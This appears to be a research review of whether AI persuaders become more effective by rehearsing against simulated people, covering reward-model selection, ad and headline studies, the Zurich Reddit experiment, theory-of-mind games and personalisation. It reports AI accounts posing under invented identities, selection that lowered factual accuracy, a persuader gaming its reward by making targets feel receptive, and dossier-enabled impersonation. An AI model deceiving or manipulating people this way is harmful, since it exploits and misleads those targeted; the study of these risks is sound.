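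The simulator moved 6.9 points less for the useless persuader than for GPT-5, and ranked that persuader last of the six. It was also less sensitive to which side the persuader took. But the designers built in the resistance to repetition, so this is more a sign that the program works as intended than a discovery about people. The beliefs in each network and the probabilities connecting them also came from language models, not from surveys of how people's beliefs fit together.

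The main evidence that the simulator is lifelike comes from another AI model, GPT-5.4, which read 50 conversations of each kind, with the changes in belief after each turn, and scored how human the target seemed. The Bayesian simulator scored 81 out of 100, real people 80, and the two ordinary simulators about 64. The judge belongs to the same family as the model that writes the Bayesian simulator's replies, which may have raised that simulator's score. A simulated conversation can also seem human even if a real person would have been convinced by a different argument.

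Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, take a simpler approach. They give the language model an equation for changing its mind, drawn from research on how people depart from perfect reasoning. Suppose a court thinks there is a 50% chance that a defendant is guilty, then hears evidence that is four times more likely if the defendant is guilty than if innocent. A perfect reasoner would raise the chance of guilt to 80%. A cautious court that moves only halfway would stop at 65%. A court that underrates the evidence, treating it as only twice as likely, would reach 67%.

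The tests used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London from 1674 to 1913. Large models could follow the equations from instructions alone, but small ones needed training, which reduced their errors by 26.5% on settings they had not practised. Small persuaders that practised against several kinds of decision-maker changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those that practised only against perfect reasoners. This held even when the target was GPT-5-mini, which was not told to reason in any of these ways.

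Practising on a variety of targets may therefore make a persuader less dependent on the quirks of one simulator. But GPT-5-mini isn't a person, and Cheng and colleagues mainly tested whether models followed the equations, not whether the equations described any particular person. The charity would find it difficult to choose the right equation for Ruth. The two imperfect courts above follow different rules but end up only two points apart, so the charity would have to watch her change her mind many times to tell which rule she follows.

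### Simulating one particular person

A simulated version of a specific person, usually based on their answers to earlier questions, is often called a digital twin. A *Science News* article about a study of these twins, *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026), reports that they don't yet reproduce the views of the people they represent. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) identifies five systematic distortions in a series of preregistered comparisons between twins and their human originals.

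Language models tend to stereotype the people they simulate. In the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that simulated survey respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. If six in ten lapsed donors dislike glossy mailings, a simulator with this fault might have almost all of them object. Ruth did complain about the mailings, but the simulator would give the same complaint to many donors who never noticed them.

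More information about the person should help. In 2024, Park and colleagues developed a way to base simulated people on interviews. Zhu and colleagues drew on it by giving GPT-4o each participant's survey answers and a written summary of their character. The charity could learn a lot about Ruth's opinions from a long interview, but it might still not learn how a letter would change them, because people often don't know what would persuade them.

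Moore's team tried to test reactions as well as opinions. They asked 84 people about the claim that social media are making people stupid, and about several related beliefs, before and after a conversation with GPT-5. They then started simulated people with matching beliefs and compared their final beliefs with those of the real people. The average error was 14.3 points out of 100 for the Bayesian simulator and 14.5 for each ordinary simulator. When the researchers instead predicted each person's final beliefs from those of other people with similar starting beliefs, the error was 15.1.

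This is weak evidence that simulators predict people better than other people do. The ordinary and Bayesian simulators performed within a quarter of a point of each other, even though repeating a single sentence could move the ordinary one from 3% to 92%. A test that barely separates the two is not sensitive enough to show that either understands anyone. The test also used only one claim, and Moore's team call it a pilot.

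The same 84 people show why individuals are so hard to predict. About half of them moved only four points on average. The rest moved an average of 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted part of the way back. A simulator in which everyone moved 23 points would match the overall average but be wrong about nearly everybody. People who heard more emotional appeals were more likely to move a lot, but the researchers hadn't assigned those appeals at random, so the appeals may not have been the cause.

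### What a persuader could rely on

Of the four kinds of accuracy, ranking has the best support, particularly for short written messages and average opinions in American surveys. GPT-4 could rank messages well enough to be useful, and newer models may well do better. Bickley notes that GPT-4's accuracy was somewhat higher for white and Republican samples, and expects simulation to be less reliable for new issues and for communities that are poorly represented online. The predicted effect sizes are unreliable, but if they are consistently exaggerated, a persuader could correct them by testing a few messages on real people. Simulated answers can also look realistic but predict a message's effects poorly.

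There is little evidence that current simulators can predict how a specific person will react. Nor is there good evidence that they can rank possible replies in a long conversation, which the most worrying kind of rehearsal would require. A better language model won't necessarily fix this, since simulated targets gave in to mere repetition in a study as recent as 2026. To test how well simulators rank replies, researchers could stop real conversations halfway, have several simulators rank the same possible replies, and then randomly assign those replies to real people.

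## Does choosing messages by simulation persuade real people better?

A simulator that ranks messages well is useful to a persuader only if its top-ranked message persuades real people more than the one the persuader would have sent anyway. The charity could test this by sending some lapsed donors the appeal that simulated donors liked best and others an appeal picked at random from the same twenty. Researchers have run few experiments like this. The closest ones suggest that choosing messages by score helps, usually modestly, and helps most when the scores come from records of how real people behaved.

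### How much a bigger search can gain

The earlier formula gives the average gain from choosing the message the simulator rates highest out of n as r × s × m(n), where r is the correlation between the simulator's predictions and the messages' real effects, s is the standard deviation of those real effects, and m(n) increases with n. Suppose s is 2 points for the charity's appeals. The table shows the average gain for a mediocre simulator, with r = 0.3, and for one twice as accurate, with r = 0.6.

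| Appeals tested | m(n) | Gain if r = 0.3 (points) | Gain if r = 0.6 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.63 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.9 | 5.8 |

With the mediocre simulator, testing a thousand appeals gains about twice as much as testing twelve, and testing a million gains about three times as much. The returns shrink because each new appeal is less likely to outscore all the earlier ones. The chance is 1 in 13 for the thirteenth appeal and 1 in 1,001 for the thousand-and-first, and an appeal that wins that late will probably win by very little. With only twelve appeals, doubling the simulator's accuracy would help about as much as testing a thousand, and so would drafting appeals that differ twice as much in their real effects.

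These figures depend on the bell-curve assumption, which leaves out overoptimisation. Suppose one draft in a thousand contains a trick like thanking Ruth for having decided to give again. Suppose also that any such draft beats all the honest ones in simulation but does 5 points worse than the average draft with real donors.

If the charity tests twelve drafts, the chance that one of them contains the trick is about 1%, and the average gain barely changes. If it tests a thousand, the chance is 63%, and the charity loses about 2.4 points on average instead of gaining 1.9. With a million drafts, one containing the trick is practically certain to win. In this example the charity would do best to stop at about forty, but it couldn't work that out from the simulated scores, because the bad drafts score highest.

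### Picking each reply with a reward model

The *Levers* experiments come closest to a direct test. In them, a reward model trained on real conversations chose each of the AI's replies from at least twelve drafts. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to the same language model with or without this selection, so the difference between the groups is the effect of selection.

For two open models from Meta's Llama family, selection added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model. Someone with limited computing power could therefore use selection to get a very persuasive system without the safeguards of commercial models.

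Selection did much less for the commercial models. In one experiment, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, it made no detectable difference. In the next, which used somewhat newer models and twenty drafts per reply instead of twelve, it added 0.8 points. The combined estimate was 0.6 points. The extra drafts can't explain the improvement, because they should raise the gain by only about 15%. The change of models might explain it, or it might be chance.

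Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that selection helped the commercial models less because their replies are more consistent, which leaves the reward model less to choose between. That would mean a smaller *s* in the formula. If we treat a whole conversation as a single choice, a gain of 2.3 points from twelve drafts implies that r × s was about 1.4 for the open models, and a gain of 0.8 from twenty implies about 0.4 for the commercial ones. If the reward model was equally accurate for both, the commercial models' drafts varied less than a third as much in persuasiveness as the open models' drafts.

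Another possible explanation is that the reward model was worse at telling the commercial models' replies apart, which would mean a smaller *r*. The main paper doesn't report how accurately the reward model predicted people's reactions, a figure that would help separate the two explanations. But the reward model had learned from conversations with GPT-4o, so it should have been more familiar with GPT-4o's style than with Llama's, which makes the researchers' explanation more likely.

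If so, selection is partly a substitute for a good model. A reward model can throw out a weak model's many poor replies and keep the good ones, but a strong model writes few poor replies to throw out. To gain much more from selection, a strong model would have to produce drafts that differ more, perhaps by trying different strategies. The models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study couldn't do this because all the drafts in a conversation followed the same instruction, such as telling stories or presenting facts. The researchers think a system that could also choose between strategies would probably do better.

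Selection also led the open models to make about 1.2 more factual claims per conversation, and the share of their claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points. In the same experiments, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of persuasive effect, so the additional claims would account for only about a sixth of the gain. The reward model must also have been selecting replies for some other quality.

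Training the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no clear effect, so choosing between new replies worked better than copying old ones. But the reward model needed tens of thousands of real conversations, which would cost nearly $190,000 at Barnes's estimate of $3.33 each. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a persuader can gain from predicting people's reactions, but much weaker evidence that it can do so with only a language model playing the target.

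### Learning from clicks

Companies that run websites already have records of how people reacted to millions of messages. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how Meta used such records to train AdLlama, a model that rewrites advertisers' text. The researchers collected past Facebook ads that were identical except for their wording and trained a reward model to predict which version would get more clicks. They then used reinforcement learning to make AdLlama more likely to write text that the reward model scored highly. The rehearsal happens during training, with the reward model in place of a simulated reader.

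Meta tested AdLlama with 34,849 American advertisers for ten weeks in early 2024. It randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or a version of the same underlying model that had only learned to imitate good ads. AdLlama increased the share of ad views that led to a click from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative increase of 6.7%. The true relative increase could plausibly be anywhere from just under 1% to 13%.

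The AdLlama result is some of the best evidence that training against predicted reactions works outside the laboratory, because the people who saw the ads hadn't volunteered for a study. But some of the gain may have come from testing on real people, since advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their ads and Meta's delivery system shows users the versions that perform best. Clicking is also a small decision, and Jiang and colleagues used clicks mainly because purchases are too rare to learn from easily.

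The training showed mild overoptimisation. The model tended to write ads that were too long, so the researchers subtracted points for length. They also penalised it for moving too far from its original way of writing, a standard precaution that keeps a model close to the kind of text on which its reward model is reliable. This penalty discourages the most unusual messages, which makes it harder to discover entirely new ways to persuade people.

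Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, tested how much the real records matter by comparing models that had learned from clicks with models that were simply asked about clicks. They used experiments by the news site Upworthy, which had shown randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article. The models had to pick which headline in each of 2,892 pairs got more clicks.

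When the researchers asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which headline it would click, it picked correctly 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable model, was correct 72.1% of the time. Training Qwen3-8B on earlier Upworthy results raised its accuracy to 86.5%. A version less than a tenth of its size reached 83.2% with such training, better than any model the researchers asked without this training.

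Under the bell-curve assumption, someone who picks the better of two random messages with probability *a* has scores that correlate with the real effects at

r = sin(π(a − 0.5)),

with the angle in radians. That gives about 0.12 for the small model before training, 0.64 for Opus 5.5 and 0.91 for the small model after training. Since the gain from selection is proportional to *r*, these differences matter far more than the number of headlines tested. The true correlations for ordinary headlines must be lower, because Jung and An used only pairs with clearly different click rates. When the trained model had to pick the best from a full set, typically of about four headlines, it was right 46% of the time, compared with roughly a quarter for guessing.

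Role-play didn't help much. On a subset of 600 pairs, eight simulated readers combined got 71% right, about the same as asking Opus 5.5 directly. Jung and An also cite a study by Alexandre Maiorano in which a panel of ten simulated readers ranked Upworthy headlines worse than a model that answered as one generic reader. The charity's time may therefore be better spent looking up which letters donors answered last year than building a detailed Ruth.

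The untrained small model also had a flaw that a search would exploit. It tended to choose headlines with question marks, which generally got fewer clicks. Both the small model and Opus 5.5 chose "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" over a plainer headline that got more than four times as many clicks per view. An editor who used the small model to choose from hundreds of headlines would probably publish many questions and attract fewer readers as a result.

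Records of real behavior have limits too. When Jung and An tried to predict how long people would watch short videos, the trained model was right only about 56% of the time, perhaps because the text contains little information about what a video is like. A model trained on clicks also learns to predict only clicks. A charity that wants monthly donations may have too few past donors to train a model on, and it would then be most tempted to use simulated ones.

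### Choosing with a simulated audience

The audience simulator that Liu, Yen and colleagues built in 2023 relied entirely on GPT-4's predictions of how people would react, without any such records. The researchers tried it on eight situations, including an airline's statement after a plane crash, a dating profile and an argument between spouses. For each, GPT-4 wrote thirty messages, and simulated listeners compared them in pairs to choose a winner. Then 652 British participants imagined being in the situation and rated how well the messages would work, from 0 to 10. Because people rated all thirty, the winner can be compared with the average message.

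The winner scored above average in five of the eight situations. The airline's statement scored 7.95 against an average of 6.03, and the spouse's message scored 7.80 against 6.18, but the dating profile scored 5.05, below the average of 5.41. Across all eight situations, winners averaged 6.4 and candidates 5.7. Messages that GPT-4 wrote after only reasoning about the situation averaged 5.9, though they scored higher than the winners in three of the eight.

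These results are a rough check on the formula. The simulated audience agreed with human raters about the better of two messages 59% of the time on average, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. The candidates' ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.8, and m(30) is 2.04. The formula therefore predicts a gain of about 0.5 points, and the researchers observed 0.7. That is about as close as we could expect with only eight winners.

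Selection failed where the simulated audience disagreed with people. It agreed with the raters only 41% of the time about dating profiles and 43% about what to say to a date who is trying on an ugly jacket, both worse than chance. In a haggling situation, the winning message offered to promote a craftsman's vases on social media in exchange for a discount. The simulated audience favored messages with this offer, but people gave them an average of 5.6, compared with 6.2 for the rest. When the researchers removed those messages, which they could do only because they had the human ratings, the new winner scored 6.6, compared with 5.85 for the original winner.

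The idea about social media came from the step that asked GPT-4 for unorthodox advice. That step is meant to make the drafts more varied, and in two of the eight situations it produced the message that people rated highest. But people's ratings of unorthodox messages also differed more from the simulator's ratings and from one another's. So seeking more original messages may raise *s* but lower *r*.

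All of these results depend on people's judgments of what would persuade them, and those judgments can be wrong. The participants did not bargain over a vase or go on a date. GPT-4 was also much less capable than current models, which might not make the mistake of recommending the vase offer.

### The Reddit experiment

A more notorious experiment tested AI-chosen messages on people who didn't know they were taking part. *Can AI Change Your View?* summarises the study, which University of Zurich researchers ran on r/ChangeMyView between November 2024 and March 2025. Members of this Reddit community post their opinions and invite others to argue against them. If a reply changes their mind, they give its writer a token called a delta.

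For each post, language models wrote 16 replies. Another model then picked one through a knockout tournament, and an account controlled by the researchers posted it. The models that saw only the post earned deltas for 17% of their replies. The rate was 18% when they also had guesses about the poster's age, politics and other characteristics, and 9% for a model trained to imitate successful comments. Human comments earned deltas 3% of the time.

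Every group used the tournament, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed. A knockout is also a fairly weak way to select messages when the judge makes mistakes. If the judge picks the better reply 70% of the time, the best of sixteen replies has a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of winning all four rounds, which is still about four times its chance of being picked at random. The audience simulator compares every pair, so one bad decision is less likely to eliminate the best message, but sixteen replies require 120 comparisons instead of 15.

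The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks because the researchers randomly assigned posts only to the three AI groups. Human writers chose which posts to answer and may have put little effort into many of their comments. It is fairer to compare the AI with the success rates of individual regular members, though they also chose their own posts. By that measure, the models that saw only the post ranked around the 98th percentile, and around the 96th among members with a long record of earning deltas. The researchers also discarded posts that were later deleted by the people who wrote them, and ended up with 478 of the original 1,061. If people who delete their posts are harder to persuade, discarding those posts would make the AI's success rates too high.

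The AI accounts also had an advantage no honest writer would have, because they used invented identities. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, they posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Inventing a history of abuse to win an argument is deceptive, and therefore manipulative, however good the argument is. A tournament that rewards only persuasiveness gives an AI judge no reason to reject such replies, and may well favour them.

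The researchers did not ask members for consent and knowingly broke the community's rule against AI-generated comments. They argued that the question was important enough to justify this, and that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The university formally warned the lead researcher but considered the risks minimal. The community had worked with other researchers before, and its moderators told Retraction Watch that they objected to this team manipulating members without asking first.

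The experiment is evidence that AI replies can change the stated opinions of people who aren't paid participants and don't know they are talking to an AI. But these people had asked for arguments against their views, which makes them unusually open to persuasion. The experiment also adds very little evidence about whether choosing messages by simulation makes them more persuasive.

### Rehearsing a live conversation

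Programs that simulate a conversation before choosing what to say are older than chatbots like ChatGPT. The system in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (2021) used a model of a person's beliefs and concerns to simulate many ways a debate with them could end. It made the argument that led to the best endings, waited for the person's answer, and simulated the rest of the debate again.

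The donation chatbot from Yu and colleagues did the same thing with a language model playing the donor. Real people found it more convincing than plain ChatGPT, but the evidence that it increased donations is weak. The probability of donating was 0.79 for people who talked to it and 0.73 for those who talked to plain ChatGPT. With about forty people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is around 0.17, so the true effect could be large, zero or negative.

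More simulation seemed to produce better replies, as judged by ChatGPT. With five simulations per reply, ChatGPT picked the rehearsed reply over an unrehearsed one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. With fifty, it picked the rehearsed reply 59% of the time. But ChatGPT also played the simulated donor, so some of the improvement may reflect its own biases.

There doesn't seem to be a newer experiment that compares two otherwise identical systems talking to real people, where only one has rehearsed on a simulated person. Such experiments are expensive because people's behaviour varies so much. In *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024), real people could give any part of $2 to charity after a conversation and keep the rest. The researchers considered the donations so noisy that they also tested their systems on simulated donors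 with four personalities, such as caring or sceptical. Simulated donors give more consistent results, but they can't show whether a system's skill carries over to real people.

### Persuaders that practise on simulated people

Most recent work trains the persuader in advance instead of having it search during a conversation. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a small Llama model to persuade another language model that held one of seven positions on a claim, from strong opposition to strong support. The persuader was rewarded for moving the target towards its side. After training, it persuaded about as well as much larger models, and the improvement carried over when different language models played the target.

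The 45 people in the study served only as judges, and nobody tried to persuade them. They read 149 conversations between AI systems and found the simulated target's changes of mind reasonable on the whole. Cheng and You themselves caution that researchers at Anthropic had found that language models' scores for persuasiveness matched human judgements poorly.

PersuArena, the simulator whose simulated people have hidden reasons for resisting, provides a stronger test of transfer between models. Liu, Shen and colleagues trained their persuader against one language model, then tested it on that model and two others not used in training. Across 60 scenarios, it won full acceptance 52% of the time from the model used in training, 75% from GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% from Claude Haiku 4.5. It did better than the untrained persuaders in the comparison on all three models, so it can't have relied entirely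 on the quirks of the one it was trained against.

The tactics the persuader learned were also fairly ordinary. It began about 80% of its conversations with a question about the target's concerns, then moved on to practical details and asked for a decision. Good salespeople do much the same, which makes it more plausible that the approach would work on people. But the simulator's designers had instructed the simulated target to check whether the persuader had made a concrete request before considering whether its own concerns had been resolved. The persuader may have learned to ask for a decision partly because of that rule.

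Different language models can also share the same faults, because they learn from similar text and developers train most of them to be agreeable. A trick may work on three models because all three give in too easily, so success with a new model is weaker evidence than success with a new person. Practising on varied targets, as the persuaders from Cheng and colleagues did, seems to teach a persuader to anticipate objections and use weak evidence more carefully, but it can't correct for faults that all the targets share.

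PersuArena also produced a clear case of overoptimisation when it varied how much the target's private answers counted towards the persuader's reward. With no weight on those answers, the best version of the persuader won full acceptance in 36% of scenarios. With a moderate weight, it won 52.5%. With twice that weight, it won only 30%, even though it improved the target's answers just as much. It had learned to make the target feel receptive without getting it to agree. The two measures diverged even though both came from the same simulated person, and a real person's decision could differ from either.

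Data from real people does not guarantee success. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model in three stages. They trained it first on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively, and then on persuasive arguments. Finally, they showed it pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to prefer the one after which a reader's opinion had moved further. When 835 Americans read the model's arguments, the training on persuasive arguments increased opinion change by 0.30 standard deviations, but the final stage added only 0.03.

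The experiment could easily have missed a gain of 0.1 or even 0.2. It also found GPT-4's arguments no more persuasive than a neutral text, which suggests the experiment wasn't very sensitive. But the training data gives another reason to expect a small gain. The two arguments in a pair usually had different readers, so the "better" argument may have gone to someone who changes their mind easily. Meta had the same problem with any single user who clicked on an ad, but it could average over thousands of users.

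## Does a model of the individual target help?

The charity could use records of how donors react to choose one letter for everyone on its list. In the most worrying form of rehearsal, the system instead works out what would move Ruth in particular. It might find a weakness that few other people share, such as her loneliness around one anniversary. Outsiders would also find this hard to catch, because only Ruth sees a letter written for her, while journalists and rival campaigns can examine one that goes to a hundred thousand people.

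In experiments so far, information about the individual has usually made AI only slightly more persuasive. One leading model persuaded people well while doing very little to find out what they thought.

### A game about working out what someone wants

Theory of mind is the ability to understand people's behaviour in terms of what they believe and want. Most tests of it involve making predictions about characters in a story. A persuader has the harder task of finding out what the target knows and wants, then using that to plan how to change the target's mind. Moore and colleagues call this "planning theory of mind", and they built an online game to test it.

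The persuader has to get the target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, which in a scenario about AI policy are the safety of language models, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target is missing four of them. The persuader and the target also want different things.

In every game, the target starts out preferring a proposal that the persuader doesn't want, say C. Learning two particular facts would make the target switch to A, the persuader's choice, but learning all the facts would make it switch to B. The persuader therefore loses if it says nothing or reveals everything. In one game, it can win by pointing out that A speeds up development, which the target likes, and that C makes models less safe, while keeping quiet about B's advantages. The persuader can win with true statements alone, but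 it must withhold facts that would have led the target to choose B, so the game tests a skill that is useful for manipulation.

In the "revealed" version, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the "hidden" version, it has to ask or guess.

A persuader can also win by luck. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two are fatal and five make no difference. Someone who reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

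P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The part before the brackets is the chance of avoiding both fatal facts, and the part inside is the chance of then including both necessary ones. The result peaks at 7.5%, with six facts.

### Three kinds of target

Moore and colleagues compared human persuaders with OpenAI's o3 on three kinds of target. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

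| Target | o3, hidden | Humans, hidden | o3, revealed | Humans, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People given values to act on | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

The rational bot always chose the proposal that best fitted its values and the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information, and rhetoric had no effect on it. When o3 could see the bot's values and information, it did far better than the human persuaders, but it did no better than chance when it had to find these out itself.

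o3 asked an average of 4.7 questions per game, compared with 6.1 for the humans. It then revealed 5.3 facts, while the humans revealed only 2.5. By the formula, someone who reveals five facts at random wins about 7% of the time, close to o3's result. Revealing two or three at random wins only 2% to 5% of the time, so the humans, who won 29%, must have chosen theirs with some care.

In the second experiment, people replaced the bot. The researchers told them what to value and paid them a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fitted those values. o3 won about half of the hidden games, although it asked an average of only 0.4 questions per game. Moore and colleagues calculated that o3 would have won 2% of these games if the bot had made the choice after the same conversations.

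Judged by their assigned values, people never chose worse than the bot would have, and in 19% of games they chose better, so these results don't show that o3 talked people into bad choices. Some of o3's success came from ordinary cooperation. People volunteered what they wanted to know, so o3 didn't have to ask. They may also have gone along with the persuader when two proposals looked equally good, whereas the bot kept its original choice.

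The third experiment came closest to normal persuasion. People acted on their own values, estimated from a survey, and a persuader could try to change those values. In one conversation, o3 seems to have done this by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems. It still asked few questions and gave a lot of information.

The experiments with people were small. Moore and colleagues excluded many games because the target's first choice didn't fit their values, so the 94% figure comes from only 18 games. In both experiments, o3's lead over human persuaders in the hidden games could be due to chance, though its lead in the revealed games is less likely to be.

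o3 did much better against the bot when it was shown the bot's mental states, although the study's title, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, might suggest that a persuader has no use for a model of its target. With people acting on their own values, its success rate rose from 43% to 94% when it had this kind of information, though that difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers relaxed their exclusion rules. o3 was poor at finding out what the target wanted but very good at using that information once it had it, so someone who already has a file on the target could make up for the weakness.

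Training might also correct it. The persuader trained in PersuArena learned to begin most of its conversations by asking about the target's concerns, although it talked only to simulated people. And o3 may not have lacked understanding. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that it may instead have had trouble planning over several steps, or dealing with a partner much less forthcoming than the people whose conversations it had learned from.

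### Newer models

These experiments used the April 2025 version of o3, so its failure against the bot may be out of date. However, the earlier o1-preview had the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), the same team found that people beat o1-preview at the game by 11%.

Tests of later models suggest improvement, though gaps remain. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues tested whether models could plant a belief in another character's mind by moving objects and directing people instead of by talking. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat humans, though its performance was less robust when the context changed. The LessWrong post *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* describes a rerun of a 2023 test of whether models can keep track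 of who knows what in a conversation. Models had improved a great deal but still did worse than people.

Models did less well at identifying hidden opponents in games. *SocialGym* (2026) tested ten models on six such games, and nine of them did no better than random guessing in at least one. The smallest models had the most trouble, while some larger ones did show skill. In Resistance, where players try to keep spies off a team, three GPT models proposed a team containing a spy 43% to 53% of the time, compared with 79% for random choice.

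None of these tests involves persuading a real person. No one seems to have published results for a late-2026 model playing the hidden game against the rational bot, though the test would be cheap because the target is a program. Until someone runs it, o3's 6% is weak evidence about what current models can do.

AISI has studied the information-gathering step with a game in which models and people try to infer a personal fact about someone from conversation. It lists inferring hidden information among the capabilities its research has demonstrated in AI models, which is another reason o3's weakness may not last. But a persuader that has discovered a fact about Ruth still has to know how to adapt what it says to that fact.

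### What personal information has added

The *Levers* experiments on British political issues provide the largest test of this. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalisation:

- They gave the model the participant's starting opinion and the participant's written explanation of it.
- They trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine further facts about the participant, such as age, gender and party.
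- They trained a reward model to use all of this information when it chose between possible replies.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64. No personalisation method added more than one point in any experiment. Telling a model to concentrate on facts, which requires no knowledge of the listener, added about 2.3 points compared with the basic instruction.

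This is good evidence against a large average benefit from that kind of information. But the models without it could still respond to what the person said, in conversations that lasted seven turns on average. The 0.43 points are therefore only the added benefit of knowing things about the person in advance. Adapting during the conversation may be worth more, and could be part of why conversations persuade people more than single messages do.

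Other studies have found more benefit from personalisation. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) summarise several in *LLM-Generated Ads*. Across four studies, Matz and colleagues found that ChatGPT's messages worked better when they were matched to people's psychological profiles. Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 demographic details about the person it was debating, and it was more persuasive than a human opponent in roughly two thirds of trials. That figure doesn't isolate the benefit of personalisation, because it also reflects GPT-4's general skill. Argyle and colleagues, using the older GPT-3, found only modest gains over a well-written generic message.

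Meguellati and colleagues also ran two experiments. In one, 400 people saw advertisements aimed at particular personality traits, and preferred the AI's version to a human expert's 51.1% of the time, which is effectively a tie. In the other, 800 people saw advertisements that used appeals meant for everyone, such as authority or popularity, and preferred the AI's version 59.1% of the time. The advertisements in the larger experiment also had pictures, which could explain some of the difference between the two results. Both experiments compared AI with human experts, and neither measured how much better a personalised advertisement did than a generic one.

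In the Reddit experiment, the AI's success rate was 18% with guesses about the poster's traits and 17% without them. With roughly 160 posts in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about eight points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The posts also explained why people held their views, and a persuader that has read someone's reasons may gain little from a guess at their age.

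### Why the results differ

Personal information helps a persuader choose a message only if different messages work on different people and the persuader can tell which will work on whom. Suppose an appeal's effect on Ruth has two independent parts. One is how well it works on donors in general, which varies between appeals with a standard deviation of *s* points. The other is how well it suits her in particular, which varies with a standard deviation of *t* points. The charity's predictions correlate at *r* with the general part and at *q* with the personal part. If everything follows bell curves and the charity weights its predictions sensibly, sending the best of *n* appeals gains on average

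gain = m(n) × √((r × s)² + (q × t)²),

where m(n) is again about 1.87 for twenty appeals. The table shows the result when *s* and *t* are both 1 point and *r* is 0.5.

| Accuracy about Ruth herself (*q*) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 (no personal information) | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 1 (perfect) | 2.1 |

Because the formula adds squares, weak information about an individual adds very little for someone who already has decent information about people in general. In this example, raising *q* from 0 to 0.2 adds less than a tenth of a point, but perfect knowledge of Ruth would more than double the gain.

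Demographic facts probably give a low *q*. Two pensioners who vote for the same party may distrust a charity for different reasons, one because it pays its director too much and the other because it once sent her a rude letter. Language models also tend to exaggerate the differences between groups, so a persuader that relies on age and party could tailor its argument to a stereotype.

The value of *t* depends on the topic. Most people know little about the details of a housing policy, so the same few facts may be news to nearly all of them, and the same reply will suit different listeners. In Moore and colleagues' game, by design, the facts that win over one target can lose another, so seeing the target's values raised o3's success against the bot roughly tenfold. Personalised advertising may fall between the two, since people's tastes differ more than their need for basic information about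 a policy.

Most of these experiments also gave the persuader little time. Conversations in the *Levers* experiments averaged nine minutes, which is long enough to find out what someone thinks about a policy, but not to try an approach, see it fail and come back the next day with a better one.

Nearly all of these studies test only whether personal information helps a persuader decide what to say. It may be more useful for deciding whom to approach. About half of the 84 people who talked to GPT-5 about social media hardly changed their minds, while the rest changed theirs a lot. A persuader that could identify the more persuadable half in advance and talk only to them would nearly double its average effect with the same messages. Experiments that assign targets at random prevent this by design, but a fraudster can choose targets freely and has good reason to look for people who are easy to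 persuade.

### Private data, long relationships and single targets

Nobody seems to have tested personalisation with the kind of information that would worry people most. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen et al., 2026) describes an AI agent that compiles dossiers on people using only public online sources. On intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts, AI agents did as well as professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers who read their own dossiers rated them as highly accurate and gave a median estimate of 30 hours for a person to do the same work. Some dossiers contained evidence of affairs, relatives the volunteer had never publicly mentioned, or a home address.

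Such a dossier would tell the charity far more about Ruth than her age and past donations. It might raise *q* a lot, or many of its facts might be irrelevant to which appeal she would answer. Paleka and colleagues studied profiling, so finding out would require an experiment that gives the profiles to a persuader. That experiment would be hard to run ethically, because participants would have to agree to be investigated, which may put them on their guard.

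Private facts can also help a persuader without improving its predictions. A caller who knows the names of Ruth's bank and her estranged nephew can pretend to be the nephew or to be calling from the bank. These details make the lie believable, so the caller doesn't need to know which arguments Ruth finds convincing. Experiments in which an honest AI adjusts its case for a policy can't measure this advantage, so their small effects don't show that the risk of fraud is low.

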